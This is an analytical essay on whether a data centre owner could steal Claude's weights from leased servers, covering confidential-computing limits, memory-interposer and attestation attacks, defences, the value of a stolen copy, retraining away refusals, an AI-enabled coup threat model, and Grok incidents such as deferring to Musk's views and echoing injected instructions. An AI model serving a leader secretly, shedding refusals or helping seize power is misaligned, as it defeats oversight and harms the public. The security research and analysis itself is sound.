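A model runs mostly on accelerators, so protecting the main processor alone would achieve little. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and an Intel processor running TDX. The server's hardware encrypts the data and commands that pass between the processor and the GPUs, and the traffic between GPUs.

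Sources disagree on whether data in a GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid say it is. Jain and colleagues write that Nvidia's chips only control access to it, because a GPU reads the weights constantly and encryption would slow it too much. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's general description of such accelerators fits the second account. If that account is right, the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, protected from a physical attacker mainly because the memory is sealed into the same package as the processor. Tapping it should take laboratory work, whereas ordinary server memory plugs into a socket.

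Nvidia's encryption also covers only Nvidia's own links. Jain and colleagues point out that it does not extend to the networks between racks, and that a single unprotected machine in a group breaks the guarantee for the whole group. A tenant could encrypt that traffic in its own software, but Asad and Grunseid measured only one server, so their figures do not include the overhead of doing so.

Within one server, protection can add little delay. In tests on well-configured systems, it slowed inference by about 1% to 3%. Training slowed by 10% to 13%, because it involves more traffic between GPUs. Some unmodified software ran 30% to 40% slower. The arithmetic took no longer, but each instruction to a GPU took about 12 microseconds more, which adds up when a program sends hundreds of separate instructions for every token. Recording the instructions once and replaying them as a group removed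 nearly all of the delay.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low estimate of the slowdown. But they ran each test with the protection on and off on the same machine, and they report that Nvidia found much the same. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies that put the slowdown at 10% to 20%. For a tenant about to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, losing 3% of capacity would waste about $93 million a month, and losing 35% would waste more than $1 billion. The tenant could plausibly accept the smaller loss in exchange for security but would probably refuse the larger one.

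Whether Anthropic could switch this on in Memphis depends on which machines it uses. Musk and xAI said in 2025 that Colossus 1 contained H100, H200 and GB200 chips, and that Colossus 2 would use GB200s and GB300s. Nvidia offers confidential computing for all of these GPU generations, but the server's main processor usually has to support it too. H100s and H200s are normally paired with Intel or AMD processors, and recent models of those processors support it. However, H100s and H200s lack encrypted links between GPUs, which Nvidia introduced with the next generation, Blackwell.

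Nvidia pairs its GB200 and GB300 Blackwell chips with its own Grace processor, which uses an Arm design. Arm has specified its own form of confidential computing, but production hardware for it was still unavailable in September 2026, so Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, had to test with an emulator. These newer machines therefore probably cannot run the full design, and the older ones can run it only with a gap. Jain and colleagues describe the successor system, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, as the largest protected group so far, covering a full rack of GPUs.

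### Attacks on the server's memory

Since the autumn of 2025, several university teams have broken confidential computing with cheap hardware. They all used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

Such a board can still be useful when memory is encrypted, because server chips use a simplified form of encryption that lets them protect far more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's earlier version for personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. On servers, the same data written to the same place always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn to recognise it. The processor also cannot check whether the data it reads back is out of date.

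WireTap and Battering RAM came first, and both worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, says the two devices cost between $50 and $1,000. WireTap's device only read memory traffic, while Battering RAM's interfered with memory addresses. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros. TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the current type, and DDRop followed in September 2026.

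| Attack | Cost of the device | What it was used against | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Defeated both secrecy and attestation |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Read protected Intel memory and broke AMD's attestation |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Extracted a key that vouches for Intel attestation, and signing keys from a protected AMD machine |
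| DDRop, 2026 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Read a protected Intel machine's memory, forged Intel attestation and interfered with AMD machines |

Earlier research had estimated that tapping server memory would cost about $170,000, and some companies that relied on trusted execution environments had argued that such attacks were practical only in a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues tapped it with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes and that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system.

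For a tenant, the theft of the attestation key is worse than an attacker reading any one machine's memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a fully updated Intel machine in good standing, and could then sign reports for software running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. In the start-up sequence described above, the key service would receive a valid signature and the right fingerprint in step 6, and would send the weights' key to a machine that the attacker could read.

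The DDRop attack makes a server's memory ignore selected writes, so the processor carries on with old data. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier DDR5 devices were bulky and forced the memory to run slowly, which might have led to their detection. The DDRop device lets the memory run at full speed. An attacker who controls the server's software needs one short visit to install the device and can do the rest remotely. In one test on an Intel machine in its default mode, the researchers switched a protected virtual machine into debugging mode, read its memory and restored the original setting. The victim's software kept running, and its attestation looked the same as before.

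The four devices attack the main processor, which is used to verify the system and handles the weights on their way to the GPUs. None of the devices reads a GPU's own memory, and no team has copied a frontier model this way.

The chipmakers have not disputed the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope, as AMD's technical paper had already specified. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change how these chips encrypt memory. The researchers advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

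The chipmakers' guarantee doesn't protect against the host's technicians, so it does little for a tenant that adopts confidential computing because it doesn't trust the host. The chipmakers' position is consistent, though, and most of their customers worry more about hackers than about Amazon.

### Attacks through software

Some attacks do not require anyone to touch the server. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can interfere with the way an AMD chip sets up its SEV-SNP protections, and then read and change the memory of protected machines or forge their attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents an attack on AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP that extracts the root secret behind their attestation keys, which undermines any assurance that a machine is running updated firmware. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover fragments of protected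 data from an AMD processor's cache.

Chipmakers can often fix flaws of this kind with updates, so they are less permanent than the physical ones. They also matter less on bare metal, where the host has no hypervisor. But new flaws keep appearing, so a tenant has to keep approving new software and rejecting old versions, and it may be exposed for months before anyone publishes a flaw.

Attestation also has a weakness when it is combined with an ordinary encrypted connection. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of combining the two, and none stopped an attacker from showing a client a genuine server's report while diverting the connection to another machine. The report shows that a trustworthy server exists, but not that the client is connected to it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Meta's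 system for WhatsApp among those affected.

A protected program can also leak information through its behaviour. The operator cannot read the program's memory but still manages it, and can watch which parts the program uses and when. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, used this to recover weights from a small neural network inside Intel's SGX. The network's code took different paths for different numbers, so they could feed it chosen inputs, watch where the path changed, and calculate the weights. They recovered all the weights in the first layer with an average error below 1%, using about 20 queries per weight. They also recovered some of the weights in deeper layers.

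Their network had only 11 inputs and ran on a main processor. Even if the method carried over to a GPU, at 20 queries per weight a model with a trillion weights would require 20 trillion carefully watched runs. The method also recovers deeper layers only under certain conditions, so it is not a realistic way to steal Claude. But the leak extends beyond SGX. According to AMD's *TDXRay* notice, researchers have since traced memory use in virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. AMD regards such leaks as known and out of scope, and tells developers to write software whose memory use does not depend on secrets. Companies that write encryption software have done this for years, but developers of AI software have had little reason to.

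### Why an owner is harder to keep out than other attackers

A data centre owner can easily afford the equipment. His advantages over a bribed technician are time, spare machines and control over what gets delivered to the site.

A data centre's owner is better placed to tamper with a server than a technician who has a few minutes alone with a rack and may ruin the one server he can reach. The owner can have engineers practise for months on identical servers that no tenant uses. He also buys the machines and decides who installs them, so his staff could fit an interposer before the tenant first logs in. De Meulemeester and colleagues list both insiders and tampering during delivery among the ways an attacker could get access. A tenant that checked its servers on the first day would find nothing unusual, because the interposer would have been there from the start.

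TEE.fail and DDRop both require control of the server's operating system. An owner who rents out bare metal does not have that control on the tenant's machines, but he has it on his spare ones. He could extract an attestation key from a spare server, use it to impersonate a protected server, and ask the tenant's key service for the key to the weights. If the service accepted any genuine chip running the right software, his engineers would not need physical access to a machine that runs Claude.

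This would leave a record. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially dangerous models, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs it. A request from a machine that the tenant had not started should stand out. But when thousands of copies of a model are restarting for maintenance, someone has to compare the key requests with the tenant's record of machines it started and act at once, because the weights are stolen as soon as the false server decrypts them.

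The tenant can encrypt the model with a different key for each site or group of servers, so that one stolen key opens fewer files. But every file contains the same weights, so one stolen key is still enough to get the model.

### What a tenant could add

A client can guard against forged attestation by accepting reports only from approved chips. Each processor has a permanent identity number, and Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* lets an organisation sign a certificate for every chip it manages. The client then checks both the chip's report and the certificate, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel and AMD have similar schemes. Because the chipmaker's own certificates tie each attestation key to one chip, a client would reject reports signed with a key stolen from an unapproved machine.

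These schemes are meant to show that a machine is in a reputable company's building rather than a criminal's. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. From a certificate issued by SpaceX, Anthropic would therefore learn only that the server belonged to the party it was worried about. The method becomes useful if the tenant inspects the servers and signs the list of them itself. The owner would then have to attack a listed machine rather than a spare. But servers break, and the owner's staff might take a listed one away for repair, extract its key and put it back.

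Tenants can close that gap by owning the hardware. Many commercial data centres already rent out locked cages for customers' own servers. An AI company that did this would buy its servers directly from the manufacturer, record each chip's identity, and send its own technicians to make repairs. The data centre's owner would still control the building and the power, and he could cut the lock, but he would no longer control the supply chain or be able to reach the servers unnoticed.

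The scale makes this difficult. If 5% of the 325,000 GPUs in SpaceX's June prospectus failed each year, the tenant's technicians would have to replace about 45 a day. Buying the machines would also remove the main attraction of the Memphis deal, which was that the data centre was ready to use. Tenant ownership is easier to arrange at sites built for one customer, such as those Anthropic is planning with Fluidstack, though Anthropic plans to lease the computing there too, according to its prospectus.

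Cameras and guards are a cheaper protection, but they help only if the tenant controls them. If the host maintained the cameras, its staff could switch them off or replace the footage. The tenant would need its own equipment, its own connection out of the building, and an agreed response for when that connection fails. Guards could not stop an owner who ordered them out, but he would have to do so openly, so the tenant could stop releasing keys and erase the machines before anyone had time to work on them.

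Tamper-evident enclosures, such as numbered seals and sealed cases, show that someone has opened a server, but only if a person the tenant trusts comes to look. Banks use a stronger version for the small devices that hold their encryption keys. A mesh of fine wires surrounds the electronics, and the device erases the keys if anyone breaks the mesh. There is no obvious way to wrap a whole rack in such a mesh, because a rack needs pipes for cooling water, draws as much power as dozens of homes and has parts that technicians must be able to replace. A mesh around only the processor and its memory would be more practical, but the manufacturer would have to build it in.

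CloakLM, the scrambling method by Jain and colleagues, is meant to protect a model's weights even after someone has copied an accelerator's memory. Software normally stores the weights in long, orderly blocks. Without any defence, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from raw memory in about eight hours. When CloakLM scattered the weights in two-megabyte pieces, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. Those 64 megabytes are made up of 32 pieces, which can be arranged in 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, different orders.

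CloakLM's scrambling cut the share of memory still in its natural sequence from over 90% to under 3% in two of the models tested. Scrambling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and did not measurably slow the model's answers. CloakLM can also flood the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

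Those are good results for a defence with so little overhead, but the models tested had at most 30 billion weights, and the attacker rebuilt the model by trying one order after another. An extra eight minutes would inconvenience a hacker, but an owner controls the building and could spend far longer than eight hours reassembling the pieces. He might also find patterns in the weights that show which pieces belong together, or he could skip the work if his engineers got the server's record of where it put each piece.

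Homomorphic encryption could in principle remove the need to trust any chip, because the server would never decrypt anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it not ready for AI inference. At the worst slowdown that Chrapek and colleagues cite, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take more than a day.

The more realistic fix is better memory encryption, with ciphertext that changes on every write and a check that data is current. Intel's chips for personal computers once had this, so the theory exists, and the remaining problem is making it work at the necessary speed and scale. It would require new processors, so it would not protect the machines already in Memphis.

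### How far AI companies have adopted it

Companies have mostly used confidential computing to protect users' messages, often on machines they own, as Apple does with Private Cloud Compute and Meta does for WhatsApp. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells something closer to what a tenant needs. Cohere's *Security Model* describes an encrypted version of its hosting service designed to keep prompts and answers from the operator of the underlying machines. In 2025, Google announced that customers could run Gemini, a frontier model, in their own data centres on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with confidential computing to protect both the model and the customer's data. That is the clearest public case of a leading developer relying on confidential computing to put weights in a building it does not control.

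Anthropic has published more of the design than most companies, but much less about how far it uses the technology. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which accompanied the 2025 paper, says the company is "researching and building" the technology and gives protecting its model weights as one of two main reasons. Anthropic has not announced that any of its hosts runs Claude this way. Some may do so unannounced, since a company can protect its weights without offering customers anything new.

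Keeping the protection secret would make less sense for users' messages, because attestation is meant to let the user's own software check it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forecast on LessWrong, gives a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. These services would improve users' privacy, and the same hardware could guard the weights, but they would still depend on processors whose makers don't claim to protect against physical attack.

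The draft SL5 standard calls for accelerators that withstand it, and the target date for companies to meet the standard is 2028 or 2029. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX end in 2029.

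## What could an owner do with a copied model?

An owner who copied a model's weights would still have to get them working. The copy would be worth stealing only if it could do something that his own models, or models he could pay to use, could not. That advantage might not last long.

### Getting the copy to run

The file reveals much of the architecture, because the names and shapes of its blocks of numbers show how many layers the model has and how large they are. Engineers would also need the tokenizer (the table that turns text into tokens) and the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. They might have to work out details of the arithmetic too, such as how the model keeps track of word order. Weights taken from accelerators' memory are harder to use than a file from a disk, because the tenant's software has split them among many chips and rearranged them for speed.

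A hacker who stole only the weights would have to solve all of this. But the owner's engineers could also copy the rest of the server, including the tenant's program for running the model, which contains most of the missing details. They could also adapt vLLM, a free program that many companies use to run openly published models. To check their work, they could buy an ordinary Claude subscription and ask both versions the same questions.

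The closest precedent is LLaMA, a family of models that Meta shared with approved researchers in early 2023. Someone leaked the weights within about a week, and a programmer had the smaller versions running on a laptop about a week later. But Meta had already published the architecture and the code to run the models, and the largest version had only 65 billion weights.

SpaceX already has the chips to run a copied model. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. A copy taken from Memphis would be the version for Nvidia's GPUs, which SpaceX also uses for Grok. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), Musk has said his companies have added more than a million AI chips since building the first Memphis site. At 32 chips a copy, 1,000 copies would need only 32,000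 chips.

He would also need engineers who understand such systems. The Signal reports that xAI's last two co-founders left in March 2026. Their departure probably matters more for designing new models than for running someone else's. SpaceX already serves Grok to the public, and Cursor's engineers built their editor to work with Claude. A small, experienced team could probably get a copy working within weeks.

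### How quickly a copy loses value

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. Someone who stole Opus 4 on its release day would have had the newest Opus for less than three months. The copy would still work as well as before, but customers would have moved on to something better. The stolen file wouldn't contain the training data or the methods that Anthropic would use to build the next model.

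The cost of building an equally good model from scratch also falls. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year. If training the original took computing worth C₀, matching it t years later would take about

C(t) = C₀ / 3ᵗ.

The computing cost of training a model as capable as the copy halves roughly every seven and a half months. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, it would be about $577 million after six months, $333 million after a year and $111 million after two years. The leading developers' training costs also rise about 2.5-fold each year, so a frontier model built a year after the theft would have the equivalent of about 7.5 times as much training as the copy. Both rates date from 2025 or earlier, and progress may have become faster since then because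 AI now does some of the research.

A copy is worth more if the owner gets it before the developer releases the model. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. A developer might hold back a more dangerous model for much longer, or never sell it, and whoever copied it would have abilities that no customer could buy.

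A stolen copy could become outdated much faster once AI can do AI research without human help. Davidson has estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over this research completely, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. By that estimate, a four-month-old copy could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. However, the thief could use the copy to build its successor. His progress would then depend largely on how much computing power he had, and an owner of data centres might have more than the developer. He could also end the developer's lease and use those machines himself.

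### Selling it, or using it to improve his own models

A secret sale makes little sense for an owner who is already very rich. A buyer would have to offer an enormous sum to make it worth risking the rent Anthropic pays him. A government or company would also want to test the model before paying, and could later resell it or let it leak, so the owner would have to rely on the buyer's discretion indefinitely. If he sold access to the public instead, customers could compare the model's answers with Claude's and might recognise the copy.

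Improving Grok is a more plausible motive. SpaceX could train Grok on the copy's outputs, which is called distillation, or have the copy grade Grok's answers. The fastest method would be to train the copy a little further and release it as the next Grok. That training might change the copy's style enough that customers wouldn't recognise it, but SpaceX's engineers would probably notice that the new model had a different architecture from the old Grok.

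SpaceX can get part of this benefit without stealing anything. Gizmodo cites a Bloomberg report that xAI's own staff frequently used Claude when they coded with AI. Peers argued in April, in *What SpaceX’s Cursor Deal Says About xAI*, that Musk was considering buying Cursor mainly because his own AI company couldn't catch up. Cursor's engineers and data will still be useful to SpaceX when today's models are obsolete. A stolen copy would close the gap faster, but SpaceX would fall behind again unless it learned to build such models itself or kept stealing them.

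### Removing the safeguards

Some safeguards on a commercial model are separate programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous material. A thief can leave these out. The others come from training the model to refuse certain requests, and anyone who has the weights can train it again.

This retraining can be very cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues retrained the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 on a single GPU for less than $200. The retrained model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests. Frontier models are much larger, and researchers have looked for ways to make refusals harder to remove, but a data centre's owner can also spend far more.

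An owner could use the unrestricted model to search a competitor's or a government's software for flaws. He would have to act quickly, because defenders with newer models would be trying to find and fix the same flaws. Surveillance is less urgent, because a model that can read ten million messages and pick out a particular politician's critics will do it just as well two years later. But surveillance takes less skill than hacking, and Grok or an openly published model could probably do it already, so hacking is the better reason to steal a frontier model.

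### Using it to gain political power

Davidson and colleagues work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that one person, or a small group, could use AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. Their argument has five main steps:

1. AI surpasses the best human experts in skills that help someone seize power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. One company can run it on an enormous scale. The researchers take a forecast that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations per second of computing in 2030, and divide it by estimates of what a human brain performs, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The result is between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent workers.
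2. This removes an old check on power. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems could replace them and might obey every order.
3. A few people gain control of these systems. The AI might openly obey one leader, or serve him secretly while appearing to serve an institution. Alternatively, he might be the only person with access to the most capable models.
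4. He turns this control into force or political office. He might command or hack military robots, build weapons in secret, or use AI's advice and propaganda to dismantle the limits on a government he already leads. He might not need a large force. In 1967, 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin.
5. He keeps power, because strikes and mutinies no longer threaten a regime whose workers and soldiers are machines.

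The first step requires AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they cannot replace an army or a civil service. *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, treats the danger as serious but lists reasons why power might stay distributed. There may be a low limit to how good AI can get at skills such as persuasion. AI may speed up its own development only slightly, so that no developer gets far ahead. Voters, journalists and officials also have strong reasons to resist, provided they can tell what is happening.

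The third step is a problem for a thief in particular, because the developer still has the original. Copying Claude would bring an owner level with Anthropic, but would not give him exclusive access to anything. Davidson and colleagues list model theft among the reasons why the number of frontier developers might grow, which would make it harder for one of them to dominate. The owner's advantage over Anthropic's customers would be that his copy would not have to refuse any requests, and no provider could review how he used it.

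The fourth step is also difficult for a chief executive. Most of the military routes work only if the armed forces have already widely deployed autonomous weapons. The exception is building a private force in secret, which Davidson and colleagues consider "riskier and less plausible" for a chief executive to attempt directly.

He might also be unable to trust the model. 80,000 Hours suggests that people seeking power may hesitate to use AI that could turn on them. This worry should be greater with a stolen model, because the thief does not know everything its developer taught it. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and says this applies to Anthropic too. A thief could try to train that refusal away, but he would struggle to confirm that this had worked before relying on the model in a coup.

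Political influence could also grow without a coup. An 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes a future in which elections continue and people grow richer, while a handful of people who control AI decide foreign policy and shape public opinion. This requires less dramatic technology than a coup. It also depends on wealth, media and connections, which someone like Musk already has, so a stolen model would make less difference.

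### Why steal a model when he can train one that obeys him?

Musk already has his own model, Grok. If he wants AI that promotes his views or follows his orders, he can have his staff train Grok to do that without using anyone else's weights. Grok's public record shows how easily its behaviour can change.

| Date | What Grok did | Explanation from xAI or Musk |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee added it without approval, and Musk was not involved |
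| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X | Someone made an unauthorised change to its instructions |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | A software update, live for 16 hours, led it to echo extremist posts by users |
| July 2025 | Searched for Musk's posts before answering some controversial questions | The model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for those of xAI or Musk |
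| November 2025 | Ranked Musk above leading athletes and thinkers | Users had manipulated it with "adversarial prompting" |

xAI's explanations are plausible, but outsiders could check them only in part. The company did not name the person who made the May change, which concerned a subject on which Musk often posts. It responded by publishing Grok's instructions and promising stricter reviews. There is no public evidence that Musk ordered any of the behaviour in the table. He has openly asked for other changes, though. In June 2025, when Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been deadlier than left-wing violence in recent years, Musk called the answer a "major fail" and said he was working on it.

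When the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 to choose a side between Israel and Palestine, it searched for Musk's posts on the conflict before answering. Its published instructions did not tell it to look for them, and Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. If so, a model may defer to its owner because it has learned who the owner is, without anyone having planned it.

These incidents involved crude changes or accidents, and the public noticed them quickly. A hidden loyalty that survived expert testing would be much harder to create, but Musk has plenty of opportunity to shape Grok's training. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he told SpaceX's employees they would be Grok's "parents" as it trained on company data.

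Training Grok to obey Musk would not make it as capable as the best models, and he has reportedly told his staff that it lags behind. In August he renamed an internal engineering chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times report of 23 November summarised by Ehsan (2026) in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, notes that the chat had that name only briefly. 凤凰网 adds that hundreds of engineers were in the chat, and that Musk warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind could lose their job.

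This gives Musk a motive he would lack if Grok were the best model in the world. If he had Claude's weights, he could train it to obey him while keeping its abilities. But the name of a chat is weak evidence of his considered opinion, since he may have been trying to shame his engineers into working harder.

He reportedly responded to falling behind by focusing on revenue, which also gives him a reason not to steal. Ehsan quotes him telling staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks". Renting machines to Anthropic and Google succeeds by that measure, and SpaceX's AI division now brings in more than half of the company's revenue. If Anthropic discovered a theft, SpaceX could lose most of the rent it collects from the two companies.

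### Which models would tempt a rational owner

A rational owner would gain very little from copying a model that is already on sale. He can pay to use it, learn from its answers and hire people who know how to build such models, and a better model will probably replace it within months. Even an owner with weaker models would be risking a great deal for a short-lived improvement. An unrestricted copy would be more tempting if he wanted to hack someone, but only while it was clearly better at hacking than the models he could use lawfully.

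An unreleased model far ahead of everything on sale would be much more valuable to copy, especially if its developer did not intend to release it. The most tempting target would be a model that could do AI research by itself, because an owner with a million chips could immediately put it to work building its own successors. The argument about seizing power is also most relevant here, because a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive one.

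Anthropic could keep such a model out of Memphis as long as only its own researchers used it. That would be harder if the model needed hundreds of thousands of chips for its research and Anthropic could not find enough elsewhere.

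## Would staff refuse, and would a theft be noticed?

An owner who wanted to steal a model would need other people to do it, and any of them could refuse, resign or tell someone. Even if they all stayed loyal, they might leave traces that the tenant could find.

### How many people it would take

The table covers a secret theft of weights from bare-metal servers without confidential computing. Nobody has published a count, so the numbers are rough guesses. The last column assumes that AI agents do as much of the work as they can.

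| Role | Task | People | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Choose the team and pass on the order | 1 | 1 |
| Site technicians | Open servers, fit devices, carry drives | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| Hardware and firmware engineers | Get into a running machine and read its memory | 2–4 | 1 |
| Network engineers | Move the data unnoticed | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| Site security | Deal with door records and cameras | 1–2 | 1–2 |
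| AI engineers | Rebuild the weights and run the copy | 3–6 | 0–1 |
| Total | | 10–19 | 5–10 |

Reading traffic would not require a team to get a copied model running. But the reading would have to continue for months, while servers broke and shifts changed, so more people might come across it.

Some of the team could take part without knowing it. A technician told to replace a faulty memory module might not realise that the new one has an interposer attached. The AI engineers would be much harder to fool, because they would wonder where a model better than their own had come from.

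If each person who understands the order has a chance q of refusing or reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that all n of them go along is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 5%, that is about 60% for ten people and 38% for nineteen. When q is 20%, it is 11% and about 1%. But people don't decide independently, since the owner would choose those he trusted most, and someone who saw colleagues taking part would probably find it harder to object. A refusal stops the theft only if nobody else can do the job or the person who refuses tells someone outside.

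Small groups can keep secrets for a long time. In 2016 the physicist David Grimes estimated leak rates from exposed conspiracies, and his lowest figure was about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, a secret shared by nineteen people would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exposed within ten years. The true rate is probably much higher, because Grimes counted everyone who might have known, including about 30,000 employees of America's National Security Agency.

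### When employees objected, and what happened

The closest precedent is from Twitter. In early December 2022, about six weeks after buying the company, Musk reportedly told staff to give an outsider "full access to everything at Twitter", with "No limits at all". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, investigated and told Congress what it found (FTC, 2024). The outsider received a company laptop and an account that was due to get more privileges than an ordinary employee's. Long-serving security staff then intervened because they feared exposing users' private data. The outsiders never got direct access to Twitter's systems, and employees looked things up for them instead.

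The security staff could cite an order that Twitter had accepted from the FTC in May 2022, which required it to control access to users' data. They had little protection from senior management. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026) confirms that the heads of privacy, information security and compliance had resigned in November 2022, and that Musk was the only director. But the FTC could question employees under oath, which gave them a reason to refuse that did not depend on their opinion of Musk's plan.

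The FTC's chair at the time wrote the letter while defending the investigation against Republican critics, and X argues that the agency used the order to interfere with free speech. X also says it has never violated the order, which is consistent with the FTC's account that the company's staff prevented a violation.

The order covers X's users and does not protect Anthropic's customers. In May 2026, X asked the FTC to cancel it, or at least end it by the close of the year, partly because compliance takes engineers away from AI. The FTC (2026) invited public comments in June. The petition was still pending on 22 July, when senators urged the agency, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office, to reject it.

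Twitter's staff found a way to give Musk much of what he wanted within the rules, so they did not have to block his project. An order to copy Claude's weights would not allow such a compromise. Objecting does not always work either. Several officials who resisted giving Musk's government team access to federal databases in 2025 lost their posts.

Many Amazon employees went along with the misuse of sellers' data. In a Wall Street Journal investigation from April 2020, carried in Fox Business' *Amazon scooped up data from its own sellers to launch competing products*, former employees described using independent sellers' data to develop Amazon's own competing products, against company policy. The investigation drew on documents and interviews with more than 20 former employees. "We knew we shouldn't," one interviewee said, as reprinted by Input, but they wanted Amazon's products to sell. Amazon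 replied that the Journal had confused public data with private data. According to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Chronology of Amazon's Representations and Contrary Facts*, a 2015 internal audit had found that 4,700 employees had unauthorised access to sensitive data about sellers.

The European Union ended its case without a final ruling on whether Amazon had broken the law. In December 2022, the European Commission made Amazon's promise not to use sellers' private data in its retail business legally binding (*Commission accepts commitments by Amazon barring it from using marketplace seller data*, 2022). The promise covers automated tools as well as employees and lasts five years, and an independent trustee monitors it. The Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover for a breach. The case concerned Amazon's shop, not the cloud business that hosts Claude, which has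 different staff and would lose customers if it misused their data.

Volkswagen's employees kept a more serious secret for nine years. Its engineers could not build a diesel car that met America's new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attracted enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions only during the test. Volkswagen admitted to the US Justice Department that junior engineers objected in autumn 2006, and that a supervisor told them to carry on and not to get caught. It also admitted that in 2012 engineers used a document to explain the software to two other supervisors, who told them to destroy the document.

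Outsiders raised the alarm in 2014, when a West Virginia University study found that two of the cars emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year, until one employee disobeyed instructions on 19 August 2015 and told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. Prosecutors alleged that at least 40 employees helped to destroy evidence (Biesecker, Krisher and Durbin, *VW pleads guilty in emissions scandal; 6 employees indicted*). The company pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in American penalties. Connor (2025), in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, put the total cost at more than €30 billion and reported that a German court had convicted four former managers and sentenced two of them to prison.

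Staff at all three companies knew the rules, so that knowledge does not explain the differences between these cases. At Twitter, the outsiders were publicly boasting about their access, and a regulator could soon ask employees what they had done. Volkswagen's regulators saw only what the company showed them until someone tested the cars on the road, and by then many employees had their own part in the fraud to hide. Amazon's staff already had access to the data, so they could use it without taking any dramatic step.

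An order to fit hidden devices in Anthropic's servers would be as clearly outside normal work as Musk's order at Twitter was. But no regulator is known to have standing power to question Memphis technicians about Claude, so staying silent would be safer for them than it was for Twitter's staff. In a managed cloud service, where the host's software already handles customers' prompts, gradual misuse like that reported at Amazon seems more likely.

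SpaceX's employees also know that people who object can be fired. In June 2022 the company fired several employees after they circulated a letter criticising Musk's behaviour. Some do talk to journalists, though, and Musk's name for an internal chat in August 2026 reached the New York Times within about three months.

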